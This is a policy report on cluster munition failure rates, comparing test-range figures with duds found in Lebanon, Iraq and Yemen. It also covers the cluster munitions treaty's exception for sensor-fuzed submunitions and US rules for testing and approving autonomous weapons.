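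A bomblet's failure rate, which counts all duds, can be much higher than its hazardous dud rate, which counts only armed ones. In an example from King and colleagues, a test of 5,000 bomblets leaves 350 duds, of which 35 are armed, giving a failure rate of 7% and a hazardous dud rate of 0.7%. The failure rate in Norway's 2006 trial was 1.11%, but only nine of the 104 duds were armed, so the hazardous dud rate was about 0.1%. This result doesn't support a true rate of 0.06%, although nine armed duds are too few to rule it out.

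Leaving out unarmed duds is hard to justify because they can still explode. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which helped write the M85 study, had expected to confirm that they were harmless. Its staff put 93 unarmed M85 duds from the trial into cement mixers for up to half an hour each, to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded. In a separate test with inert bomblets, one light blow with a hammer could be enough to arm the fuze. The mixer test was harsh, and most of the duds survived it, but people do pick up and move duds they find. At one site in Lebanon, a boy reportedly picked up a bomblet and threw it onto the village rubbish tip.

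In May 2007 Germany proposed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have stopped the use of bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate", which counts only armed duds, of 1% or more. If one dud in ten is armed, as in Norway, a type of bomblet could meet that limit with a total dud rate of almost 10%.

### What the British and Norwegian tests found

British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74% of their M85 bomblets would fail, a figure from the army's acceptance tests. In 2005 the British Army tested its stock again on a Norwegian range, and 2.3% failed. The Ministry of Defence then merged the two sets of results and reported a rate of 1.9%.

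Norway had told other governments in 2004 that its 1% limit on duds applied in any terrain or weather. This position became awkward when the press reported the British result and a dud rate of 2.04% for Norway's own M85s. The defence minister ordered the larger 2006 trial, in which the army fired 192 shells.

The failure rate in that trial averaged 1.11%, but it differed between the two firing charges. With the lower charge, 58 of 6,272 bomblets failed (0.92%), and with the higher one, 46 of 3,136 failed (1.47%). If the army had used only the lower charge, it could have announced that the bomblet met the limit.

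Even that announcement would have been premature. In a statistical annex, King and colleagues set out how many bomblets a tester needs when some of them fail. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p after seeing s duds, the tester needs the smallest n for which

the sum, from k = 0 to s, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bomblets out of n. The sum is the chance of seeing s duds or fewer if the true rate were exactly p. With no duds, this reduces to the 3/n rule. In a test of 10,000 bomblets with a 1% limit, the tester can accept at most 83 duds, not 100. By the same formula, a bomblet with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would match or beat Norway's lower-charge result about 30% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a rate below 1%.

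The 0.06% claim is even harder to support. It would require testing 4,992 bomblets and finding no armed duds, or testing 10,000 and finding at most one.

The annex advises a tester who finds too many duds to keep testing until the sample is large enough for that number to be acceptable. This gives the bomblet several chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly passing it above 5%. Fixing the sample size in advance avoids this problem.

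### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

Israel did not publish where it had fired M85s or how many, so the researchers had to work out both from evidence at the sites. They used empty casings, heavy base sections and other debris to estimate how many shells had opened over a site, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Deminers then searched the surface and used detectors to find duds buried up to 20 centimetres deep. The researchers photographed the duds their teams found, partly because Israel had also used a bomblet with the same body as the M85 but no self-destruct device.

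They identified 107 places where one of these two bomblets had fallen and confirmed that 19 were M85 sites. They studied six in detail and reached a firm failure rate for three.

| Site | Shells counted | Bomblets | Duds counted | Failure rate | What the researchers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804, near Aytarun | 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% | Three duds that the Lebanese army reported clearing but whose positions nobody could verify |
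| CBU 805, near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% | One shell that failed to open |
| CBU 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% | 43 duds from three shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened |

Several of these choices made the bomblet look more reliable. The first site probably had three shells, not four, which would raise the rate to about 13%. At Bafliyah, counting every dud from all four shells would have given a rate of 25%. The researchers excluded shells that had malfunctioned to measure the reliability of the bomblet itself, but a dud is equally dangerous to a farmer whether or not its shell malfunctioned.

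At the other three sites, people had removed too much of the evidence to calculate a firm failure rate, but the rate was clearly above 1%. One site had about 20 duds in an area 50 metres by 50 metres. At a 1% failure rate, leaving that many duds would have taken some 40 shells, all aimed at the same small target.

The study's weakness is that its sites were not a random sample. Deminers knew of a strike only if somebody had reported duds there, so they would have missed any shell whose bomblets all exploded. This could have inflated the estimate of about 10%, but it can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as the single shell at Bafliyah did. That many shells would hold 4.9 million bomblets, while Israeli press reports suggested that the army fired about four million of all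 types in the entire war. M85s were a small part of that total.

The sample was also small, with 42 duds from 392 bomblets across the three sites. That is a dud rate of 10.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 14% if the bomblets failed independently. The Mines Advisory Group, a clearance charity, gave a lower estimate of 1.5% to 3% for another M85 site after a quick visit, but it recommended a full search, which it expected to find more duds.

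Some of the duds lay among houses. In April 2007 a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden. Clearance teams had already removed at least 17 M85s from the surface of her garden and those around it.

### Why the tests looked so much better

Because the Norwegian range was hard gravel, nearly all the bomblets exploded on impact, and the self-destruct device set off only 26. Without the device, the trial would have left 130 duds (a failure rate of 1.38%) instead of 104.

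The 1% claim would have been false even if the self-destruct device had worked perfectly. The device would have removed the nine armed duds but left the 95 unarmed ones, which were just over 1% of the bomblets.

About half the M85 duds in Lebanon from shells that had opened normally were armed, so armed duds made up around 5% of all bomblets, compared with 0.1% in Norway. The self-destruct device worked about three times in four in Norway. If it had worked as well in Lebanon, roughly one bomblet in five must have armed itself, landed and failed to explode on impact, compared with fewer than one in 250 on the Norwegian gravel. The impact fuzes alone seem unlikely to have done some fifty times worse, so the self-destruct device probably failed more often too, perhaps because a single fault, such as a bad detonator, disabled both it and the impact fuze.

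The firing charge may explain part of the difference. A bigger charge makes the shell spin faster, which strains the fuze and makes damage during ejection more likely. In Norway the failure rate rose once the shell spun at more than about 160 turns a second. King and colleagues did not know which charge Israel had used in Lebanon, but armies usually fire this type of long-range shell with high charges, which would spin it at 185 turns a second or more. Israel and Britain also have guns with longer barrels than Norway's, and these can fire the shell even faster.

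Other explanations for the gap are weaker. Bomblets also collided or exploded in mid-air during the Norwegian trial, so such damage doesn't obviously account for it. The Israeli bomblets, which dated from 1990, were older than the Norwegian ones but well stored, and the researchers doubted that a few extra years mattered much. Crew error is also a weaker explanation, because the gun crews were professionals and were not under fire.

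The ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard, so the hard gravel on the test range cannot fully explain the good test results. The study shows convincingly that the M85 did much worse in Lebanon than on the range, but it is less conclusive about why.

More realistic tests are possible but difficult. In 1999 Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the range, found no bomblets caught in them and concluded that vegetation made no difference, but in Lebanon olive trees caught a large number. In 2006 the testers stopped for a day because the noise of strong wind interfered with the microphones that recorded explosions. After firing into deep mud or dense woodland, they would have had to find every dud there, which is slow and dangerous.

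### From percentages to duds: one shell and Basra

At a failure rate of 1%, shells that carry 49 bomblets each leave about one dud for every two shells fired on average, and about 39% of shells leave at least one. At 10%, each shell leaves about five duds on average, and fewer than one shell in 100 leaves none.

British artillery fired 2,098 shells carrying 102,802 M85 bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra. At the 0.74% failure rate that commanders assumed, about 760 bomblets would have become duds. The figure would be about 1,030 at a 1% rate and more than 10,000 at the rate found in Lebanon.

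Nobody surveyed the Iraqi sites systematically. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there, remembered finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which would mean about 4,000 to 8,000 in all. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the evidence from Lebanon better than it fits the army's tests. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that investigated the war, thought the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces into using the weapon less carefully, in which case the promise would have increased the danger to civilians.

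### Why the treaty has no exemption

In April 2007, Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, told a meeting of experts that 47 states had committed themselves to a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians (*Statement of Dr Philip Spoerri*, 2007). The states still had to decide which munitions fit that description. Britain circulated a draft that would have banned only bomblets without a fail-safe device, and other states wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. Austria and Norway owned M85s, which an exemption would have let them keep, but they suspended use of the bomblets and opposed the exemption.

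King and colleagues published their study in December 2007, before negotiators met in Dublin the following May to agree the text. Besides reporting figures from Lebanon, they raised practical objections to a threshold. Governments would have had to agree on the ground, firing charge and sample size for tests, and on whether a bomblet with a good average could pass despite a bad result at one charge. Most states and manufacturers kept their test data secret, so other countries could not have checked whether a bomblet complied. A rule that only required a self-destruct device would have been easier to check, but a manufacturer could have satisfied it with a device that seldom worked.

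The study also warned that a threshold might encourage armies to use approved bomblets more freely. Even the most reliable fuze cannot protect people who are in the target area when the bomblets arrive, and a single shell can scatter M85s over about three hectares.

In slides for the talks, Norwegian People's Aid argued that the number of duds matters more than the rate. It used the example of Basra, where Britain would have left at least 1,000 duds even at a rate of 1%. This argument does not depend on the Lebanese survey and would still apply if a maker did achieve 1% in combat.

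The treaty agreed in Dublin does not exempt munitions just because they have self-destruct devices, and it sets no maximum failure rate. It does exclude certain munitions with a few larger bomblets that seek out individual targets. Østern says the M85 study informed the negotiations. She is not a neutral judge of her own work's influence, and governments had other reasons to want a simple ban, but the treaty matches the study's recommendation.

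### The case for newer designs

The M85 failed less often than the older bomblets. The UN-backed centre that coordinated clearance in southern Lebanon thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all the cluster munitions used there, most of which were American types without a self-destruct device. If all four million bomblets used there had been M85s with a 10% failure rate, they would have left about 400,000 duds instead of a million. An army that is going to use cluster munitions anyway would do much less harm with the M85 than with the older types.

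It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the self-destruct device. The M85 was also newer and better made than the American bomblets. The Israeli bomblet with the same body but no device would have been a much better comparison, but the six sites the researchers analysed in detail were all M85 sites. In the Norwegian trial, the device reduced the number of duds by a fifth.

The United States never joined the treaty. Its 2008 policy set a limit of 1%, an approach the treaty's negotiators had rejected. In *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the analyst Ryan Boone explains that a later revision kept the limit for new weapons but let the armed forces continue using existing stocks after 2018. Boone defended the revision as a way to avoid a "self-imposed capability gap" while the services developed better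 weapons. The revision also shows how easily a government can relax a limit it has set for itself.

Some newer shells carry far fewer bomblets. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an online catalogue of weapon remnants, includes debris from Israel's M999 shell, which reportedly holds nine. The same entry quotes a report in The Guardian that Israel appears to have used cluster munitions in its 13-month war in Lebanon. Even at a failure rate of 10%, a shell with nine bomblets leaves about one dud, compared with five from a shell of M85s. Reducing the number of bomblets per shell is a better answer to the argument about numbers than a lower failure rate in tests, provided that the army doesn't fire five times as many shells.

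In its notice of withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Lithuania wrote that newer cluster munitions have "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct features, thereby minimizing humanitarian concerns", and that it was committed to adopting them. The passage names no munition and gives no failure rate. The withdrawal took effect in March 2025. Article 36 still requires Lithuania to review any cluster munition it acquires, but its reviewers must now rely on general rules because the specific ban no longer applies.

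When it re-released the M85 study that September, Norwegian People's Aid replied that the only notable new self-destruct designs since 2008 were Russian, and that no cluster munition on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. It also answered the common argument that every weapon leaves some duds by comparing two versions of the American ATACMS missile. At a 10% failure rate, 500 missiles with single warheads would leave 50 duds, while 500 of the cluster version, with 950 bomblets each, would leave 47,500.

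The dispute came up again in September 2026, when the treaty's members held a review conference in Vientiane, Laos. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest annual totals on record. That total does not separate older bomblets from those with self-destruct devices, so it doesn't show whether the newer ones are safer.

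Delegates in Vientiane also heard the results of a new technical study of current bomblets with self-destruct devices. According to Norwegian People's Aid, which commissioned it, the study found "no clear evidence" that technical developments had overcome the fundamental humanitarian problems. This wording does not rule out a newer bomblet that is much better than the M85, but a state that believes one exists would have to prove it.

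Proving that a self-destruct device fails less than 1% of the time when it is needed would require a different kind of test from Norway's. Testers would have to see the device work about 300 times in a row. On hard gravel, where the M85's device was needed about once in every 270 bomblets, that would take about 80,000 bomblets. Testers could use far fewer by firing onto soft ground or by deliberately disabling the impact fuze, though disabling the fuze would not reveal faults that affect it and the self-destruct device at the same time.

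## Sensor-guided submunitions and the exception in the cluster munitions treaty

The treaty that banned the M85 makes an exception for another kind of submunition. An M85 is meant to explode wherever it lands, whereas a sensor-fuzed submunition scans the ground as it falls and fires only if it detects something that resembles a target, usually an armoured vehicle. Makers of these weapons claim two safeguards. The first is that the weapon discriminates in the law-of-war sense, because its sensor picks out military vehicles and so spares civilians. The second is that a submunition that finds no target destroys or disables itself, so few duds remain.

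### How the submunition searches and fires

BONUS, a Swedish and French artillery shell, carries two such submunitions. The weapons analyst Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The shell ejects two containers 800 to 2,200 metres above the ground. They slow down and release the submunitions.
2. Small wings unfold and make each submunition spin 15 times a second while it falls at 45 metres a second, or three metres per turn.
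3. Its sensors sweep the ground in a tightening spiral, covering up to 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds. One measures heat by infrared, and the other measures shape with a laser.
4. If heat and shape both match a stored profile, an explosive charge folds a metal dish into a slug and drives it into the vehicle's thin roof at more than two kilometres a second.
5. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself after a set time or on impact. If that fails, a deactivation feature, in most such weapons a short-lived battery, should leave it unable to fire.

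Germany's SMArt 155 shell also carries two submunitions, which hang from parachutes and search with infrared and radar. The American CBU-105 is a bomb that releases ten canisters on parachutes. Each canister uses a small rocket motor to spin and throw out four disc-shaped warheads called skeets. A skeet that finds no target should destroy itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground.

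### What the sensor recognises

A match means that an object has about the right heat, height and width. BONUS ignores anything too tall, too flat or too wide, which may be enough to distinguish a tank from a bus, but it can't distinguish an army lorry from a civilian lorry of the same model. According to Jenzen-Jones, most existing sensor-fuzed weapons have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, although newer models do better. He gives no error rate for any of the five munitions he examines.

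Armies also use the profiles to avoid wasting expensive warheads on cheap targets. A profile that admits only tanks does this and also protects civilians. But an army that wants to hit trucks as well needs a wider profile, which will also admit many civilian trucks.

Even when a submunition's sensor correctly identifies a military vehicle, it cannot detect who is inside. In 2015 several people near Hajjah, in Yemen, told Human Rights Watch they had heard that cluster munitions had hit a military truck with a family in it. The story was second-hand and it is uncertain which weapon was used, but no sensor designed to identify vehicles could have detected the family.

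### The five conditions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions defines a cluster munition as one that scatters explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) then takes a munition out of the definition if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
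- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 bomblet meets none of the exception's five conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) wrongly describes some of these conditions as alternatives, which would exempt a bomblet with no sensor as long as it had an electronic self-destruct timer.

Anyone can check the number and weight of the submunitions by counting and weighing a sample. The other three conditions concern what the submunition is designed to do and what it is fitted with. None specifies how often the sensor must choose correctly or how often the self-destruct mechanism must work. The article's stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", but it sets no test of whether a munition does so. Justice Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster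 Munitions Act* (2014) defines even the count by design, exempting a munition "designed to contain" fewer than ten submunitions.

The "single target object" also does not have to be military. A submunition that attacked every warm vehicle it found could meet the condition, so the exception does not depend on the makers' claim about distinction. The general rules on attacks still apply to such a weapon, and a state bound by Article 36 still has to review it.

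Meeting the five conditions is little evidence that a weapon performs well. SADARM, an American shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions, meets all five, yet the US Army stopped buying it in 2000, largely because it was expensive and its submunitions were unreliable. In Iraq in 2003 the army fired 108 of the shells, containing 216 submunitions, and credited them with hitting 48 vehicles. The figures don't show how many of the other 168 submunitions missed, found no target, destroyed themselves or became duds.

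### Which munitions qualify

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Seeks a single target | Electronic self-destruction and deactivation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Both | Outside the ban |
| SMArt 155 | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes | Both | Outside the ban |
| CBU-105 | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | Both | Banned |
| M999 | 9 | Unpublished, probably under 4 kg | Apparently not | Electronic back-up fuzes; deactivation unclear | Apparently banned |

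Whether the treaty bans the CBU-105 depends on what counts as a submunition. Its maker, Textron, did not count the skeets. If only the canisters counted, the ban would not cover the bomb, because at 29 kilograms each they are too heavy for the treaty's basic definition. Jenzen-Jones rejects that reading because the bomb releases the skeets and they work by exploding. He thinks the skeet meets the "single target" condition, but he notes a difficulty, which is that its copper plate forms one large slug and 16 smaller ones that can hit people and unarmoured vehicles nearby.

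Israel's M999 shell, whose US Army version is called the XM1208, holds nine bomblets, the most the exception allows. According to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025), a proximity fuze sets off each bomblet about 1.5 metres above the target area, with four back-up fuzes in case it fails. Such a fuze responds to the distance to the surface below. Published descriptions mention no sensor to detect a particular target, so the bomblet would burst whether or not soldiers were below it. Without such a sensor, the shell falls under the ban even though it meets the limit on bomblets.

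The weight probably does too. Nine bomblets of more than four kilograms each would weigh over 36 kilograms. That is about four fifths of the weight of a complete BONUS shell of the same calibre, which would leave little for the steel body.

Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the treaty, but the ban has still affected the M999. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Elbit bought the shell's developer in 2018 and then dropped the product after investors in member countries objected. Tomer, a new state-owned company, now makes the shell for the Pentagon under a $210 million contract signed in September 2025.

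The design goal for the XM1208 is a failure rate below 1%. When The Intercept asked for the actual rate, an army spokesman replied that the shell had passed "all required testing" and gave no number. Two months after the contract, the army asked manufacturers about making up to 30,000 shells a year. That many shells would hold 270,000 bomblets. If the army fired them all and met its goal, up to 2,700 bomblets could be duds.

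There is little evidence from the field. The Guardian's 2025 report on Lebanon included photographs of a spent M999 shell. *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (The National, 2026) reports that a researcher for the Cluster Munition Monitor, the treaty campaigners' annual survey, said the project could not independently verify allegations of Israeli use in Lebanon since 2023. A spent shell can't show how many of its nine bomblets failed, and Jenzen-Jones told The Intercept that no public data exist on the failure rate in use.

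### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The CBU-105 has a much fuller public record. American law allowed the export of cluster munitions only if no more than 1% of their submunitions stayed unexploded "after arming", across the range of intended conditions. In 2011 the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales named the CBU-105 as the only type that complied. The US Department of Defense gave the same assurance in its notice of a sale to Saudi Arabia, and in 2013 it ordered 1,300 of the bombs for the kingdom. They would hold 52,000 skeets, so a 1% failure rate would leave 520 duds.

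A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen in March 2015. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) documents at least six CBU-105 attacks in the following year. After three of them, people found canisters with skeets still attached.

The clearest count of unexploded skeets comes from a quarry at Amran, which aircraft attacked on 15 February 2016. Workers photographed nine: four still attached to one canister, two attached to each of two others, and one loose on the ground. If a single bomb fell there, more than a fifth of its 40 skeets failed. At a 1% failure rate, it would take about 22 bombs, on average, to leave nine duds.

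At Sanhan, near the capital, a guard told Human Rights Watch that he saw at least 20 unexploded skeets after an attack in May 2015. A photographer later counted 11 canisters there, one more than a single bomb holds, so at least two bombs had fallen. Two bombs carry 80 skeets, so 20 duds would be a quarter of them. The guard belonged to a military unit with ties to one side in the war, and photographs confirm only some of what he described.

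Three of the six documented attacks left failed canisters, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that almost always works. These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many bombs the coalition dropped and people photograph duds more readily than empty ground.

It is less clear that the bomb broke the American rule, because the rule counts only skeets that fail after arming. A skeet arms through the spin of the canister and its own flight, so the eight of the nine duds at Amran that were still attached to canisters had probably never armed and may not count. Israel Military Industries also left unarmed duds out of its "hazardous dud rate" for the M85. The exclusion is better justified for skeets, because bomb-disposal experts who had handled unexploded ones told Jenzen-Jones that they were "orders of magnitude safer" than other submunitions. But unexploded skeets still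 contain explosive, and armed groups can reuse them.

Some of the harm came from skeets that did explode, so even a failure rate of zero would not have prevented it. During an attack on the port of al-Hayma in December 2015, witnesses saw the wind carry parachutes towards a fishing village 1.5 kilometres away. The explosions there wounded a woman and two children in their homes, and doctors had to amputate the woman's lower leg. It is unknown whether the skeets had identified something in the village as a target or self-destructed after finding nothing. Jenzen-Jones asks what happens to the slug when such a warhead self-destructs. The question is serious because the skeets do so 15 metres above the ground.

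Textron's spokesman, David Sylvestre, said the skeets were made for armoured vehicles and were "not intended to target human beings at all". But Human Rights Watch found no damaged armoured vehicles at any of the sites. Sylvestre also said the company was not in the plane dropping the bomb, and that use too close to civilians was "not supposed to happen". Saudi Arabia admitted using the weapon once, against vehicles.

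In May 2016 the US government suspended deliveries of the bombs to Saudi Arabia because they had been used in or near civilian areas, but it did not withdraw its claim about the failure rate. The Monitor's *United States* adds that American law required buyers to promise to keep the bombs away from any civilians they knew about and out of places where civilians normally live. The Saudi agreement left out the second promise, and a senior defence official called the clause "incomplete".

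Textron announced the end of production that August. In a securities filing quoted by Inside Defense, the company cited reduced orders and said the political environment had made it difficult to get sales approved. It still described the bomb as "smart, reliable" and fully compliant with American policy and law, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016).

### Design criteria or performance criteria

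The American performance rule cleared the CBU-105 for export, but the treaty's design rule banned it. This partly supports the design rule. The treaty bans the CBU-105 because it has too many warheads and each is at least 600 grams too light. More warheads do mean more duds, but the warheads' weight did not make the canisters fail. Jenzen-Jones points out that a single canister dropped alone, with four warheads of more than four kilograms each, would be lawful under the treaty. Such a canister could fail in the same way as those at Amran.

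Critics he cites call the limits on number and weight arbitrary, since neither can be shown to reduce the risk from duds. A Russian submunition would also be banned in a bomb that carries fifteen but permitted in a rocket that carries five. This criticism seems too harsh on the number limit. A BONUS shell can leave at most two duds, even if all its submunitions fail, whereas M85 shells in Lebanon left about five each on average. Armies could cancel that advantage by firing more shells, but they have good reason not to, since the US Army paid about $57,000 for each BONUS shell in 2018.

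The strongest practical argument for design criteria is that other governments can check them. Negotiators refused a failure-rate threshold partly because a maker could improve its test results by choosing hard ground or a gentle firing charge. Under design criteria, though, governments can check only that a self-destruct mechanism is present, so a poor mechanism meets the requirement as well as a good one.

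Performance criteria measure what matters to people on the ground, if the tests are realistic and somebody outside the company sees the data. Testing a weapon like BONUS need not be prohibitively expensive. To support a claim of a dud rate below 1%, 300 submunitions would have to work without a dud. That would take 150 shells, worth about $8.5 million, or 12% of the value of the American contract. Repeating the test on mud, in woodland and in snow would multiply the cost, and testing for the sensor's mistakes would also require civilian vehicles on the range.

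It works best to use design conditions to decide which weapons may be considered and field data to decide whether they stay in service. American policy since 2017 has instead treated the tests as alternatives. A new cluster munition qualifies if no more than 1% of its submunitions fail once properly released, if it has certain design features, or if the treaty does not ban it. A maker whose weapon fails one test can therefore rely on another. BONUS qualifies under the third, so no one has to show how often it works.

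## The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its rules for weapons that select their own targets, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires much more evidence than the US rules for cluster munitions, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

The claimed safeguard is the ability to distinguish lawful targets from civilians. In a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government argued that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The directive sets out what evidence officials need before they rely on such a claim.

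Since the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the directive is policy that the department can rewrite. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often think it does, and does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects or approves each target. The 2023 text doesn't require one either.

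### What the tests have to establish

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it by hand.

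Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

1. work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures;
2. complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator;
3. be robust enough that failures are unlikely and do limited harm.

Designers also have to protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily and see what the system is doing, and they must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

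The limits on time and area are probably the easiest to test, because they depend on a clock and a position. Testers can fly a munition to the edge of its search area, cut the radio link and check that it breaks off the engagement. They also need to repeat the test while jamming satellite navigation, since a munition that miscalculates its position could leave the area without triggering the limit.

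Testing a weapon against an enemy who adapts is harder, because the enemy can keep inventing new disguises. The directive makes such a test feasible by limiting it to "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, but somebody still has to judge what the enemy could do.

The directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the aims of the mission, and testing should be stricter when a mistake could do more harm. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. One weapon could therefore pass after 300 error-free trials and another only after 3,000, and both would comply. Some flexibility is sensible in rules that cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts for trucks, but an outsider who knows only that a weapon complies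 doesn't know how often it makes mistakes.

Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any further change requires enough testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. If new software adds or alters an "operating state", the Pentagon's operational test office can order tests of that state, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. This approach suits conventional software, where engineers can list states such as searching, tracking and attacking. But a retrained recognition model may keep the same states and still classify a white van differently. The general requirement to test changes still applies, but the directive leaves the amount of testing to officials' judgement.

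Developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. This ability would be valuable in a war, but each correction is another change that needs testing.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Every weapon under the directive needs testing and a legal review. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Laboratory work and early experiments need no approval because they come before formal development. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype.

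| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the equipment, procedures and training confirm it |
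| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item, though the tests must take account of unintended attacks |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. For example, a munition approved for use against tanks in the desert would probably need another review before the army used it against trucks in a city. This rule is more specific than Buchan's test of a "material change".

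Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, by hitting equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, again by hitting equipment;
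- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

To count as semi-autonomous, a weapon must attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A BONUS shell would probably count as semi-autonomous when gunners fire it at a column that an observer has found, because they rely on the shell's small search area to keep other vehicles out of the sensor's view. A loitering munition with the same sensor would be autonomous if the army sent it to find any tank within 50 kilometres.

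Some cases fall between these two. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks under the original order.

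The first exemption also depends heavily on how the department intends to use the weapon. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described operators making the final decision on each attack. If the armed forces buy such a drone only for use with an operator's approval, it may not need senior review. The safeguard is then a procedure, which is much easier to change than a sensor, although commanders need specific approval before they use a weapon outside its exemption.

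The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of it, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). But the exemption for defending unmanned vehicles was new, and the researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it depended heavily on the word "defending". A robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it came near enemy tanks, it could fire at them, because tanks count as equipment even though they usually have people inside.

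The revision also extended the exemption for defending bases to weapons located away from the base. Breaking Defense notes that such a weapon could keep firing after an enemy had cut its link to its human supervisor. This might save lives in a missile attack, but it might also kill people if the system fired in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review, but the three senior officials would no longer have to check that the testing was adequate.

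### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson stated that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or the department had waived it. The United States already had weapons able to select targets. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, for example, have automatic modes for defending against massed attacks, but weapons of that kind were exempt under the 2012 text too.

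Officials have been less open since then. In January 2023 they declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through senior review. That August, a senior official told DefenseScoop, a defence news site, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) also quotes a spokesperson who refused to discuss any particular weapon. None of these statements includes an approval, a refusal or a test result, so they don't show how strictly officials apply the rules.

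In July 2026 Just Security knew of no report that the US military was deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the department had not directly denied doing so.

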